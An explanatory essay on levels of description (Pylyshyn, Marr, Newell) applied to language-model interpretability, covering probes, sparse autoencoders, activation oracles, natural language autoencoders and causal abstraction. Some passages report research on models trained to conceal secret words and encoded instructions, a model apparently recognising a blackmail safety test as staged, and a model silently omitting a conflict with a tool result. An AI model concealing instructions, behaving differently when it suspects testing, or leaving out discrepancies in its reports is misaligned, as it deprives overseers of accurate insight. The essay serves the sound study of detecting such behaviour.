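# Levels of explanation for interpretability findings in language models

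## Three levels of description and where a language model fits them

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained models. Its main subject today is the large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers do not write the rules that such a program follows. They feed text to a network of simple numerical units, and an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the network until the predictions improve. Researchers who look inside may report that the model knows a certain fact, that it follows a certain rule, or that certain numbers in a certain layer rise and fall together. Each of these reports uses a different level of description, which is a vocabulary, such as meanings, symbols or physical states, for describing and explaining a system's behaviour.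 The idea comes from older arguments about minds and computers, and it is easiest to understand with a much simpler machine.

### One calculator, three descriptions

Someone types 89 + 12 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 101. We can describe this event as addition, where two numbers go in and their sum comes out. We can also describe it as a procedure on digits, which adds 9 and 2 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10. Or we can describe it as transistors switching between a high and a low voltage.

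All three descriptions are true of the same fraction of a second, but they are useful for different questions. The display shows 101 and not 102 because 89 and 12 add up to 101, and the same explanation would work for an abacus. A sine takes longer than a sum because the calculator's method needs more steps for a sine. If parts of a digit are missing from the display, someone has to look at the electronics, because neither the arithmetic nor the method helps explain the fault.

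The middle description also depends on how the machine encodes its numbers. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the decimal sum with its binary version, 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. The numbers are the same, but the digits differ and the carries occur in different places.

In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Zenon Pylyshyn asked nine such questions about a calculator and sorted them by the kind of answer they need. Some are hard to sort. For example, the last digit of a result is sometimes off by one because the calculator's registers, which store numbers, hold only so many digits. Register size is a property of the machine rather than the method, but it is hardly a physical property, since calculators with quite different electronics can share it. Pylyshyn called this in-between layer the architecture.

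### Meanings, symbols and matter

Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, worked out this scheme in his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984). The semantic level describes what a system's states are about and what the system knows or aims at. The symbolic level describes the discrete items that the system can recombine and the rules that operate on those items according to their form. The physical level, which is biological in people, describes what carries out the operations.

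For Pylyshyn, a level is justified by generalisations that no other vocabulary can express. People react more slowly after drinking alcohol, and only biology explains that. People also turn up to a lecture because they have read that it will take place. Any sentence with the same meaning would have brought them, even though those sentences share no physical property. In *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge*, Pylyshyn (1987) remarked that an electromechanical description already covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it believes the room is too cold does not justify a separate level. He added in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the 1984 book, that a generalisation describes a phenomenon without explaining it if nobody can connect it, even sketchily, to a mechanism.

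One of his invented cases shows how easily an observer can explain a regularity at the wrong level. A sealed box emits electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after two long-short pairs. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, where a single short pulse is *e*, a double one is *i*, and two long-short pairs are *c*. The pattern therefore comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*", not from the circuitry, where an engineer might look for it. If the box transmitted German, the regularity would disappear even with the same wiring.

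Pylyshyn posits a symbolic level between meaning and matter to explain how behaviour can depend on representations of things that may not exist. Knights rode out in search of the Holy Grail, and that goal explains what they did whether or not there was a Grail, so the Grail itself cannot have caused their behaviour. He presents it as the working assumption of cognitive science that the system contains physical codes for what it represents, and that the physical form of the codes produces the behaviour. Logic works in a similar way. One can derive "P" from "P or Q" and "not Q" without knowing what P and Q stand for, so a machine that responds only to the shapes of the expressions can still draw the right conclusions.

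Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, made a stronger case. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states and could be described by its transitions between them, but that description can't express the general rule for addition, which has to be stated as a rule for turning one expression made of numerals into another. For a machine to follow the rule, every difference in meaning that matters to the rule must correspond to a physical difference, and that physical difference must be what makes the machine behave as it does. Pylyshyn concluded that for systems that draw inferences, "no connectionist device, however complex, will do" (connectionist devices are now called neural networks). This conclusion goes further than his premises, which show how the rule must be stated and what a machine needs to follow it, but not that a trained network lacks these physical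 differences.

A code has a vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. The two need not resemble each other. For example, the phrase "nine metres" is no longer than "four metres". Pylyshyn thought that psychologists had confused vehicle and content. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map and then pictured it. The further a place was from the one they had just been attending to, the longer they took to "see" it. Most researchers concluded that the mental image itself has spatial extent. Pylyshyn replied that a representation of a larger distance is not itself larger, and that the delay might reflect what people believe about distances rather than the medium in which they imagine them.

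### Marr's levels and Newell's

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, arrived at a similar-looking scheme in *Vision* (1982). His computational level describes which problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps, and the implementation level describes how a physical system realises them. Marr illustrated the "why", which is easy to overlook, with a cash register, an example that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in. Addition has that property, so it is the right function for a till to compute. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* that the computational level's particular contribution is to relate a mechanism to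 the environment that determines what it needs to compute.

Marr and Poggio's 1976 paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* listed four levels rather than Marr's later three. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, is where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. Pylyshyn placed his architecture close to this level.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started from the levels that computer designers use: devices, circuits, logic and programs. Each level has its own medium. Circuits process voltages and currents, logic processes bits, and programs process symbolic expressions. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981), a presidential address published as a journal article in 1982, proposes another level above the program, with knowledge as its medium. The system at this level is an agent with goals, possible actions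 and knowledge. It follows a single law, the principle of rationality, under which the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

The knowledge level has almost no parts. At lower levels, engineers change behaviour by assembling components differently, whereas behaviour at the knowledge level depends only on what the agent knows and wants. Newell also argued that no structure inside the agent is identical to its knowledge. A chess player can work out an unlimited number of truths about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn and whether it still can if the bishop moves, and no finite structure lists them all. An observer ascribes knowledge to the agent to predict its behaviour, while the agent uses symbols and processes that produce the relevant part of that knowledge in time. Newell admitted that the resulting predictions are patchy.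 They are good for whether a man will find his own bedroom, but poor for whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up.

McClamrock, in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels are often treated as the same as Pylyshyn's semantic, syntactic and physical levels, and he thinks the three-level picture is misleading whichever names are used. The lower two pairs match fairly well, but the top levels differ, even for the calculator. At Marr's top level, one can say that the calculator computes addition and that addition suits the job without mentioning any internal state. Pylyshyn's semantic level adds that one register stands for 89 and another for 12, which is a claim about the contents of internal states. Newell's level requires goals, which a calculator does not obviously have. Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the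 Field*, trace the differences to what each author wanted levels for. Marr's levels separate kinds of question, Pylyshyn's separate kinds of generalisation, and Newell took his to be properties of the machine itself, independent of any observer.

The gap between the top two levels has practical consequences for language models. Ku and colleagues treat the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, as a computational-level fact. They describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who use this objective to predict that a model should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30, but with 17% accuracy when it was 29, a number that is less frequent in ordinary text. The training objective explains this difference, but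 it leaves open how GPT-4 counts and what any of its internal states represent. Kelly writes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the objective constrains the system, but many different internal organisations might satisfy it.

### What is inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text roughly as follows. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position in the text. This vector is called the activation at that layer and position. In large models it has thousands of entries, also called units.

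Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the current position and each earlier one by how well their vectors match the current one, then outputs a mix of the information at those positions, weighted by the scores. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so later components can use the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine all these operations. They are set by training and stay the same in ordinary use, whereas activations change with every input.

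A single unit seldom represents a single thing. Suppose a network has to keep track of two quantities, *a* and *b*, with two units. It could store *a* in one unit and *b* in the other, or it could store *a* + *b* in one and *a* − *b* in the other. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the units in the second scheme hold 4 and 2. Neither number alone determines *a* or *b*, but half their sum is *a* and half their difference is *b*. This scheme is a small distributed representation, in which each item is spread across many units (here, both) and each unit helps encode many items. To raise *a* by 1 and leave *b* alone, one adds 1 to both units. This change follows a direction, a fixed line in the space of activations along which one can read or change a value. Large models appear to represent more items than they have units by using directions that partly overlap, which interpretability researchers call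 superposition.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, consists of 26 attention heads and identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. An intervention is a deliberate change that researchers make to an internal state to see how the output changes.

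Interventions matter because a probe can decode information that the network never uses. Ku and colleagues therefore treat activation patterns as only a first map, and ask for direct manipulation before concluding that a pattern has a causal role.

A feature is a direction, or some other part of the activations, that researchers take to stand for one property. He et al. define features as meaningful and interpretable neural representations. Their examples include both a vehicle, an edge detector in a vision model, and a content, the concept "Golden Gate Bridge". "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" may therefore mean that a certain direction exists or that the direction is about the bridge, and the second claim needs additional evidence.

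### Where the weights belong

The physical level is harder to identify in a language model than in the calculator, because it depends on which algorithm one wants to explain. Engineers run the network as a program on chips. The program multiplies a list of numbers by a table, adds the result, applies a function and goes on to the next layer. If the chip is the physical level, this program is the algorithm, and the weights are some of the data it works on. Interpretability researchers, however, typically ask about a procedure that the network learned in training. For subject-verb agreement, for example, He and colleagues sketch a possible procedure: locate the subject, identify whether it is singular or plural, then choose the corresponding form of the verb. The weights and activations implement that procedure, as the transistors did in the calculator.

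| Marr's level | Taking the chip as the system | Taking the trained network as the system |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Work out the network's output for a given text | Continue the sentence with a verb that agrees |
| Algorithmic | Multiplications and additions, layer by layer | Locate the subject, identify its number, choose the verb form |
| Implementation | Transistors, memory, number formats | Weights and activations |

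Newell observed that programmers can build almost any programming system inside another, and do so whenever they create a new language. Pylyshyn insisted that such a "virtual machine" is as much a real physical machine as the one the factory delivered, and differs from it only in its initial state. By that standard, a running network is a real physical system too.

However, a programming language comes with a manual that defines where the machine ends and the program begins, and a trained network does not. Some of the network's properties, such as the number of layers or the length of an activation, are like the calculator's register size. Engineers fix them before training, they are the same on any chip, and they limit the procedures the network can learn. The weights are harder to place because they both hold what the model has learned about the world and determine the operations it performs,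 and no boundary inside them separates the two.

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, concludes that Marr's scheme is useful but is a leaky abstraction when applied to language models. In programming, a leaky abstraction is a simplification that fails to hide the details beneath it. Angelou argues that the system itself does not determine where one level ends and the next begins, so researchers have to choose where to draw the line and justify their choice. Even "the algorithm" could mean either the procedure that adjusts the weights during training or the computation that the finished model performs. Angelou still keeps the scheme, and ends with a pragmatist proposal for studying these models.

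Blurring between the levels seems harmless as long as people specify the system and the task. For questions about what a model has learned, the natural system to describe is the trained network. Its physical level begins with weights and activations and continues down through code, number formats and chips, where a rounding error or hardware fault can occasionally change the output.

Researchers do not always say which system they mean, so they sometimes assign the same findings to different levels. Ku and colleagues place comparisons of a model's behaviour with its training objective, or with the laws of probability, at the computational level. They place methods from cognitive psychology, which study patterns of error, judgments of similarity and word association, at the algorithmic level. Every method that examines the network's internals counts as implementation, including circuits, sparse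 autoencoders and activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen places in the network. For Kelly, implementation means the transformer design and the hardware, which engineers understand well. Kelly treats discoveries about circuits and directions as evidence about the algorithmic level, which he considers poorly characterised. Most interpretability research so far has addressed implementation, according to He and colleagues. Their apparent disagreement with Kelly about the state of the field arises mostly because they and Kelly count different things as implementation.

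The sorting by Ku and colleagues is awkward because it leaves the algorithmic level to methods that don't examine a model's internals. Such methods can suggest an algorithm. For example, models that handle both images and text sometimes attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do under some conditions, and these errors become more likely when objects share features. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process several objects in parallel, with representations that reuse the same features. The inference is reasonable, but errors are rarely enough to identify one procedure. Pylyshyn made the same complaint about computer models of the mind in general, since a computer and a schoolchild can get every sum right by quite different operations. Ku and colleagues also concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

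It is probably better to assign levels to claims than to methods. Ku and colleagues, for example, classify induction heads under implementation. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. A claim about which head in which layer does this is at the physical level, and researchers can check it by disabling the head. The claim that the head follows the rule "find the previous occurrence, copy its successor" is about steps and representations, and testing it requires sequences where this rule and alternative rules predict different tokens. The claim that the rule helps predict text because text repeats itself is computational in Marr's sense, and the evidence for it comes largely from the text.

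He and his colleagues recommend that every study state the level of its main claim. This advice matters most for claims about rules, because a network may not have a description at that level. Newell pointed out that only special kinds of electronic circuit can be described in terms of logic. Researchers have to find out case by case whether training has produced a network that similarly has a genuine symbolic level above the arithmetic.

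## What a finding about meaning explains

Philosophers have long argued about what justifies the step from a physical claim, such as that a certain direction exists, to a semantic one, such as that the direction is about the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding asks how researchers could test a language network for each of three conditions that many philosophers accept.

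### Three criteria and their tests

Harding divides a network at one layer. The layers below it turn an input into an activation, and the layers above it turn the activation into an output. The activations at that layer represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
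- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. An invented example shows why an explanation might need all of them. BERT, an early language model from Google, judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation can be right only if some state in BERT carries information about parts of speech, later layers use that information, and the state has the wrong value for this sentence.

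Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the criteria to a network small enough to check by hand. Given a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, the network should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. With a smile written as 1 and a frown as 0, one hidden unit computes the first face minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and each replaces a negative result with 0. Two smiles give (0, 0), while a smile and a frown give (1, 0). The pair of units is the vehicle, and its content is whether the two expressions match. The units carry this information, and the network needs it to answer correctly. If the input is two matching shapes and two smiles, the right answer is yes. Setting the units to (1, 0) on this input produces a misrepresentation, and the network answers no, as it would if the faces differed.

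Researchers have to find such vehicles in a trained network by experiment. The usual test for information is a probe. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines the relevant quantity as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If half the subjects in a set of test sentences are singular and half are plural, the uncertainty about grammatical number is one bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time for both singular and plural subjects leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activation carries at least 0.53 bits about number.

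A successful probe meets only the information criterion. Mutual information is symmetric, so a sentence carries as much information about the activation as the activation does about the sentence, but we wouldn't say the sentence represents the activation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. For representation, it also requires that later operations in the system be sensitive to what the state is about. A probe can't show this, because the network may never use what the probe decodes. Yetman makes a similar point with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A walker uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

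To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Harding's *ablate* intervention has to target the information in the form that later layers decode and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If it also damages something else, a drop in performance is weak evidence of use. To test for misrepresentation, Harding adds two interventions, *modify* and *correct*, which change how the later layers interpret the property.

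In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on Othello and then trained probes to read from its activations which tiles were on which squares. When they changed an activation from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network therefore uses these activations to choose its moves, and they can misrepresent the real board.

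Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the criteria. Yetman's list of conditions omits it, and Chalmers regards it as a standard for judging theories of content, which does not settle what any given state represents. Geiger and colleagues raise a practical difficulty. Suppose a trained network handles every pair correctly except one mismatched pair, which puts it in the state it normally enters for matching pairs. One can say that the network misrepresents this pair as matching, or that the state accurately represents an odder property, "matching, or this particular pair". The odder description fits the network's causal structure perfectly, while the ordinary one fits it only nearly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary description may still be better if it is simpler and predicts more, or if some larger system treats the wrong answer as an error. Harding avoids the problem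 by taking as given a task and a measure of which outputs are better. On either approach, the claim that a state misrepresents something presupposes a view of what the network is supposed to do.

### What content adds to an explanation

In Pylyshyn's scheme, explanations of behaviour that appeal to content can cover cases that have nothing physical in common. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. If the squirrel has a goal and represents where things are, one explanation covers every case, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time.

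Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a comparable case in early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a tool that turns activations into text produced references to Russian well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The explanation that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker accounts for both answers without depending on either word. Four other transcripts, which switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern.

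This explanation is incomplete, because it isn't obvious why a model that represents the user as a Russian speaker should answer an English prompt in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some, with prompts translated into English but responses still in the original language.

### Beliefs, goals and a log of thoughts

Many findings about meaning concern single concepts, and Chalmers argues that such findings are not enough to explain what a system does. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this or because it has this as a goal. Philosophers call states such as belief, desire and intention propositional attitudes,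 and Chalmers calls the project of finding them in AI systems propositional interpretability.

He proposes thought logging as its central challenge. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system to list the system's attitudes over time. In his miniature example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A logger could instead record only active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, and omit standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights.

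In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem: how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network. They still lack an accepted theory for deriving attitudes from them. Chalmers observes that most existing theories rely on some mixture of information and use. Many also make content depend on a system's surroundings, so that whether a state is about water depends partly on its causal connections to water. If those theories are right, even complete knowledge of the network would not be enough to determine what its states are about.

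Current methods produce only fragments of a log. Causal tracing damages a computation and then restores parts of it to see which ones bring back the answer. Researchers used it to find a middle layer that matters for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then edited that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome and advised flying there. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit did not produce a robust belief.

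Causal tracing and ordinary probes also cover only propositions that a researcher has chosen in advance. Feng and colleagues loosened this restriction with separate probes for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country. Together these yield propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders give a more open-ended list, but it consists mostly of concepts rather than propositions, and some entries may not even be concepts. Chalmers points out that a unit that is active when a model flatters its user may correspond to a disposition to flatter, which a system can have without having the concept of flattery. Chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, consists of sentences and can include goals, but it often misstates what led to the answer.

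To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat then represents the current temperature and has a goal temperature. Pylyshyn saw no use for a semantic level in a thermostat. The two disagree less than this suggests, since one can attribute attitudes to a thermostat and still deny that they explain anything extra. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better. He thinks attitudes are still worth finding because people can understand them, and because they give a system's reasons and capture generalisations that the algorithm obscures.

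### Does every concept have its own feature?

Sparse autoencoders encouraged a bolder hope, that a long enough list of features would describe everything a model computes. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against this view in 2024 and called it the strong feature hypothesis. He took apart the assumptions behind it:

- Weak linear representation: networks represent some things as directions.
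- Strong linear representation: everything a network represents has a direction of its own.
- Superposition: a layer can hold more of these directions than it has units.
- Monosemanticity: each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation.

Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak linear claim, and he mostly accepted superposition. He criticized the strong linear claim and monosemanticity, which together imply that a complete list of features would fully describe the model. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a network might use one direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That direction would have a clear function but would mean nothing to someone who looked only at the model's inputs and outputs.

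He also doubted that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. Is *dog* simple, or is it a compound of the breeds? A larger catalogue does not necessarily help. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with room to spare could learn nine directions, one for each combination, and the longer list would hide how the network works. (This is one of several ways in which a network's set of features can fail to be unique.)

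His deeper objection is that explaining a model's abilities by its features can lead to a regress. If a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, someone still has to explain how the feature recognises Arabic, since a feature that detects only the letters of the alphabet is different from one that also responds to grammar. If each explanation appeals to a further feature, the regress never ends.

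Smith's alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet does. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but no part of it stands for that thing. A chess player probably has a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on the mental board is about as hard as choosing one on the real board. At some point the player must be disposed to move a knight correctly without looking up a rule.

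AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a larger example. It evaluates positions and searches through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. Some state of the program must record this choice, and researchers could find that state. But there may be no state that represents the reason for the choice, other than the entire search.

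This matters for safety because some researchers had proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether any were dangerous. Smith points to bacteria, which pursue reproduction effectively without any internal statement of that goal. A model could pursue a goal in the same way, and even a complete list of its features would not include that goal.

Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and that a better title would have called the hypothesis wrong. He now thought the regress had probably always ruled out any version that included monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? He still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploration and debugging. He thought a version of the hypothesis that keeps the directions but assumes nothing about their meaning was more defensible,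 though he doubted that version too.

A defender of features can reply that a feature doesn't have to understand anything. According to the functionalist view that Geiger and colleagues set out, an internal state gets its content from its causal role, meaning what normally produces it and what it produces in turn. The two units in their small network don't understand sameness. They represent it because matching faces put them in one state, mismatched faces put them in another, and later units use that difference to produce the right answer. The explanation ends in subtraction, so nothing inside the network has to interpret the units.

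This reply stops the regress, but anyone who makes it must grant much of what Smith argues. If role fixes content, researchers can't determine a feature's meaning just from the texts that activate it most strongly. Smith had found this himself in small models, where some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their most activating texts suggested a narrower meaning. He also agrees that function gives representations their meaning. The reply also can't restore the strong linear claim, because causal role gives content to a vehicle, and in the AlphaZero example the reason may have no vehicle.

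### Translating activations into text

Someone still has to work out what each feature in a list means. A newer approach trains language models to describe activations in sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations from a target model and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles learned to answer questions about instructions the target model had received, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a text was positive in tone, and give the words just before or after the activations. To pass an activation to the oracle, they rescaled it and added it to the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in the question.

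They then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed encoded instructions and concealed them, and for these the figures were 59% and 52%.

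Oracles need training questions with known answers, and a leading question may prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use a natural language autoencoder, which involves no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the reconstructor is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

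Both models first learn from summaries written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance between activations and their mean. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically obtained 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

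This score measures how well the text encodes the activation, not whether the text is true. The two models could in principle have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input, and training did not make these rarer. Themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser's description included a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

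Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with a short extra phase of training, in which another language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they continued this training for longer, the descriptions became vague. Oracles can be vague too, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

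Even a correct description of an activation may not come from the activation itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods for describing activations, using questions such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions, but was given only the input text and no activations. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copy and the better of the two methods both averaged 64%. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the copy averaged 68% and the better method 61%. In a further experiment, the verbalisers had knowledge that the target model lacked, and they made up answers from their own knowledge.

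Later tests address part of this criticism. The secret words that Karvonen and colleagues looked for did not appear in the prompts. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the period of a book, the native language of an essay writer and the age of a blogger. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen could not report when asked. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so a more capable reader could find more of this information without the descriptions.

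### What a correct translation leaves out

By Harding's criteria, a true description, like a successful probe, shows only that the activation carries some information. An intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. The reconstructor makes such interventions fairly easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", which the model tended to rhyme with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to mention a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it at high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

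Some descriptions closely resemble entries in the log that Chalmers has in mind. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but declined. The description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had not written anything like this. Such remarks tended to become rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made their tests more realistic, as one would expect if the remarks reflected a belief about being tested.

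Showing that the attitude really is belief is harder. The researchers also applied their measure to 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and it flagged two of them. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had apparently responded to the topic rather than to a belief about the situation. The researchers also caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. A continuous log is also hard to produce because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to describe every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

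Descriptions have also been a poor guide to what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one question with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A language model then had to work out from the description alone whether the square had influenced Qwen. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

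A description also leaves out the steps of the computation. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers needed a different method to see why that answer prevailed. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features affect a particular output. The graph indicated that the model attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's result. None of this explains how the network arrived at 491. The descriptions would be equally accurate whether the network worked digit by digit, like the calculator, or in some other way.

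## How a higher-level description is tested against a network

To test whether a network adds digit by digit, researchers need to know what it would have done if an intermediate result had been different. The theory of causal abstraction lets them make this kind of test precise by treating the network and the proposed procedure as two causal models and checking whether a change to one has the same effect as the matching change to the other.

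### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from other variables. The small network of Geiger, Harding and Icard, which compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, has a symbolic counterpart with seven variables:

- A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are the four items, each written as 0 or 1.
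- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, and 0 if they don't.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and 0 if they don't.
- C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 if they aren't.

C is the answer, where 1 means "same" (both pairs match, or neither does) and 0 means "different". To run the model, one fills in the items and computes the other variables in order. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0, which means "different".

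An intervention overrides a mechanism, most simply by holding a variable at a constant value. If we set B₂ to 0 on this input, B₂ no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 1. The second pair still matches, but the model now answers as if it did not.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its units are the variables, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Researchers can run it on any input and override any unit, so they can compare it directly with the symbolic model.

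### When two models match

Call the network L, for low level, and the symbolic model H, for high level. Two maps connect them. The map τ turns a state of the network into a state of the symbolic model, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the symbolic model. The models match if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. To get the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and convert the result into symbols. To get the right side, we convert the intervention into symbols first and then run the symbolic model. The two results must match. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour. It also covers what would happen if internal states were different, so two systems can give the same answer to every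 input and still fail it.

The simplest way to build the maps τ and ω is to group variables. Each high-level variable gets its own set of low-level variables and a rule for computing its value from theirs. These rules determine both maps. If the condition holds, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

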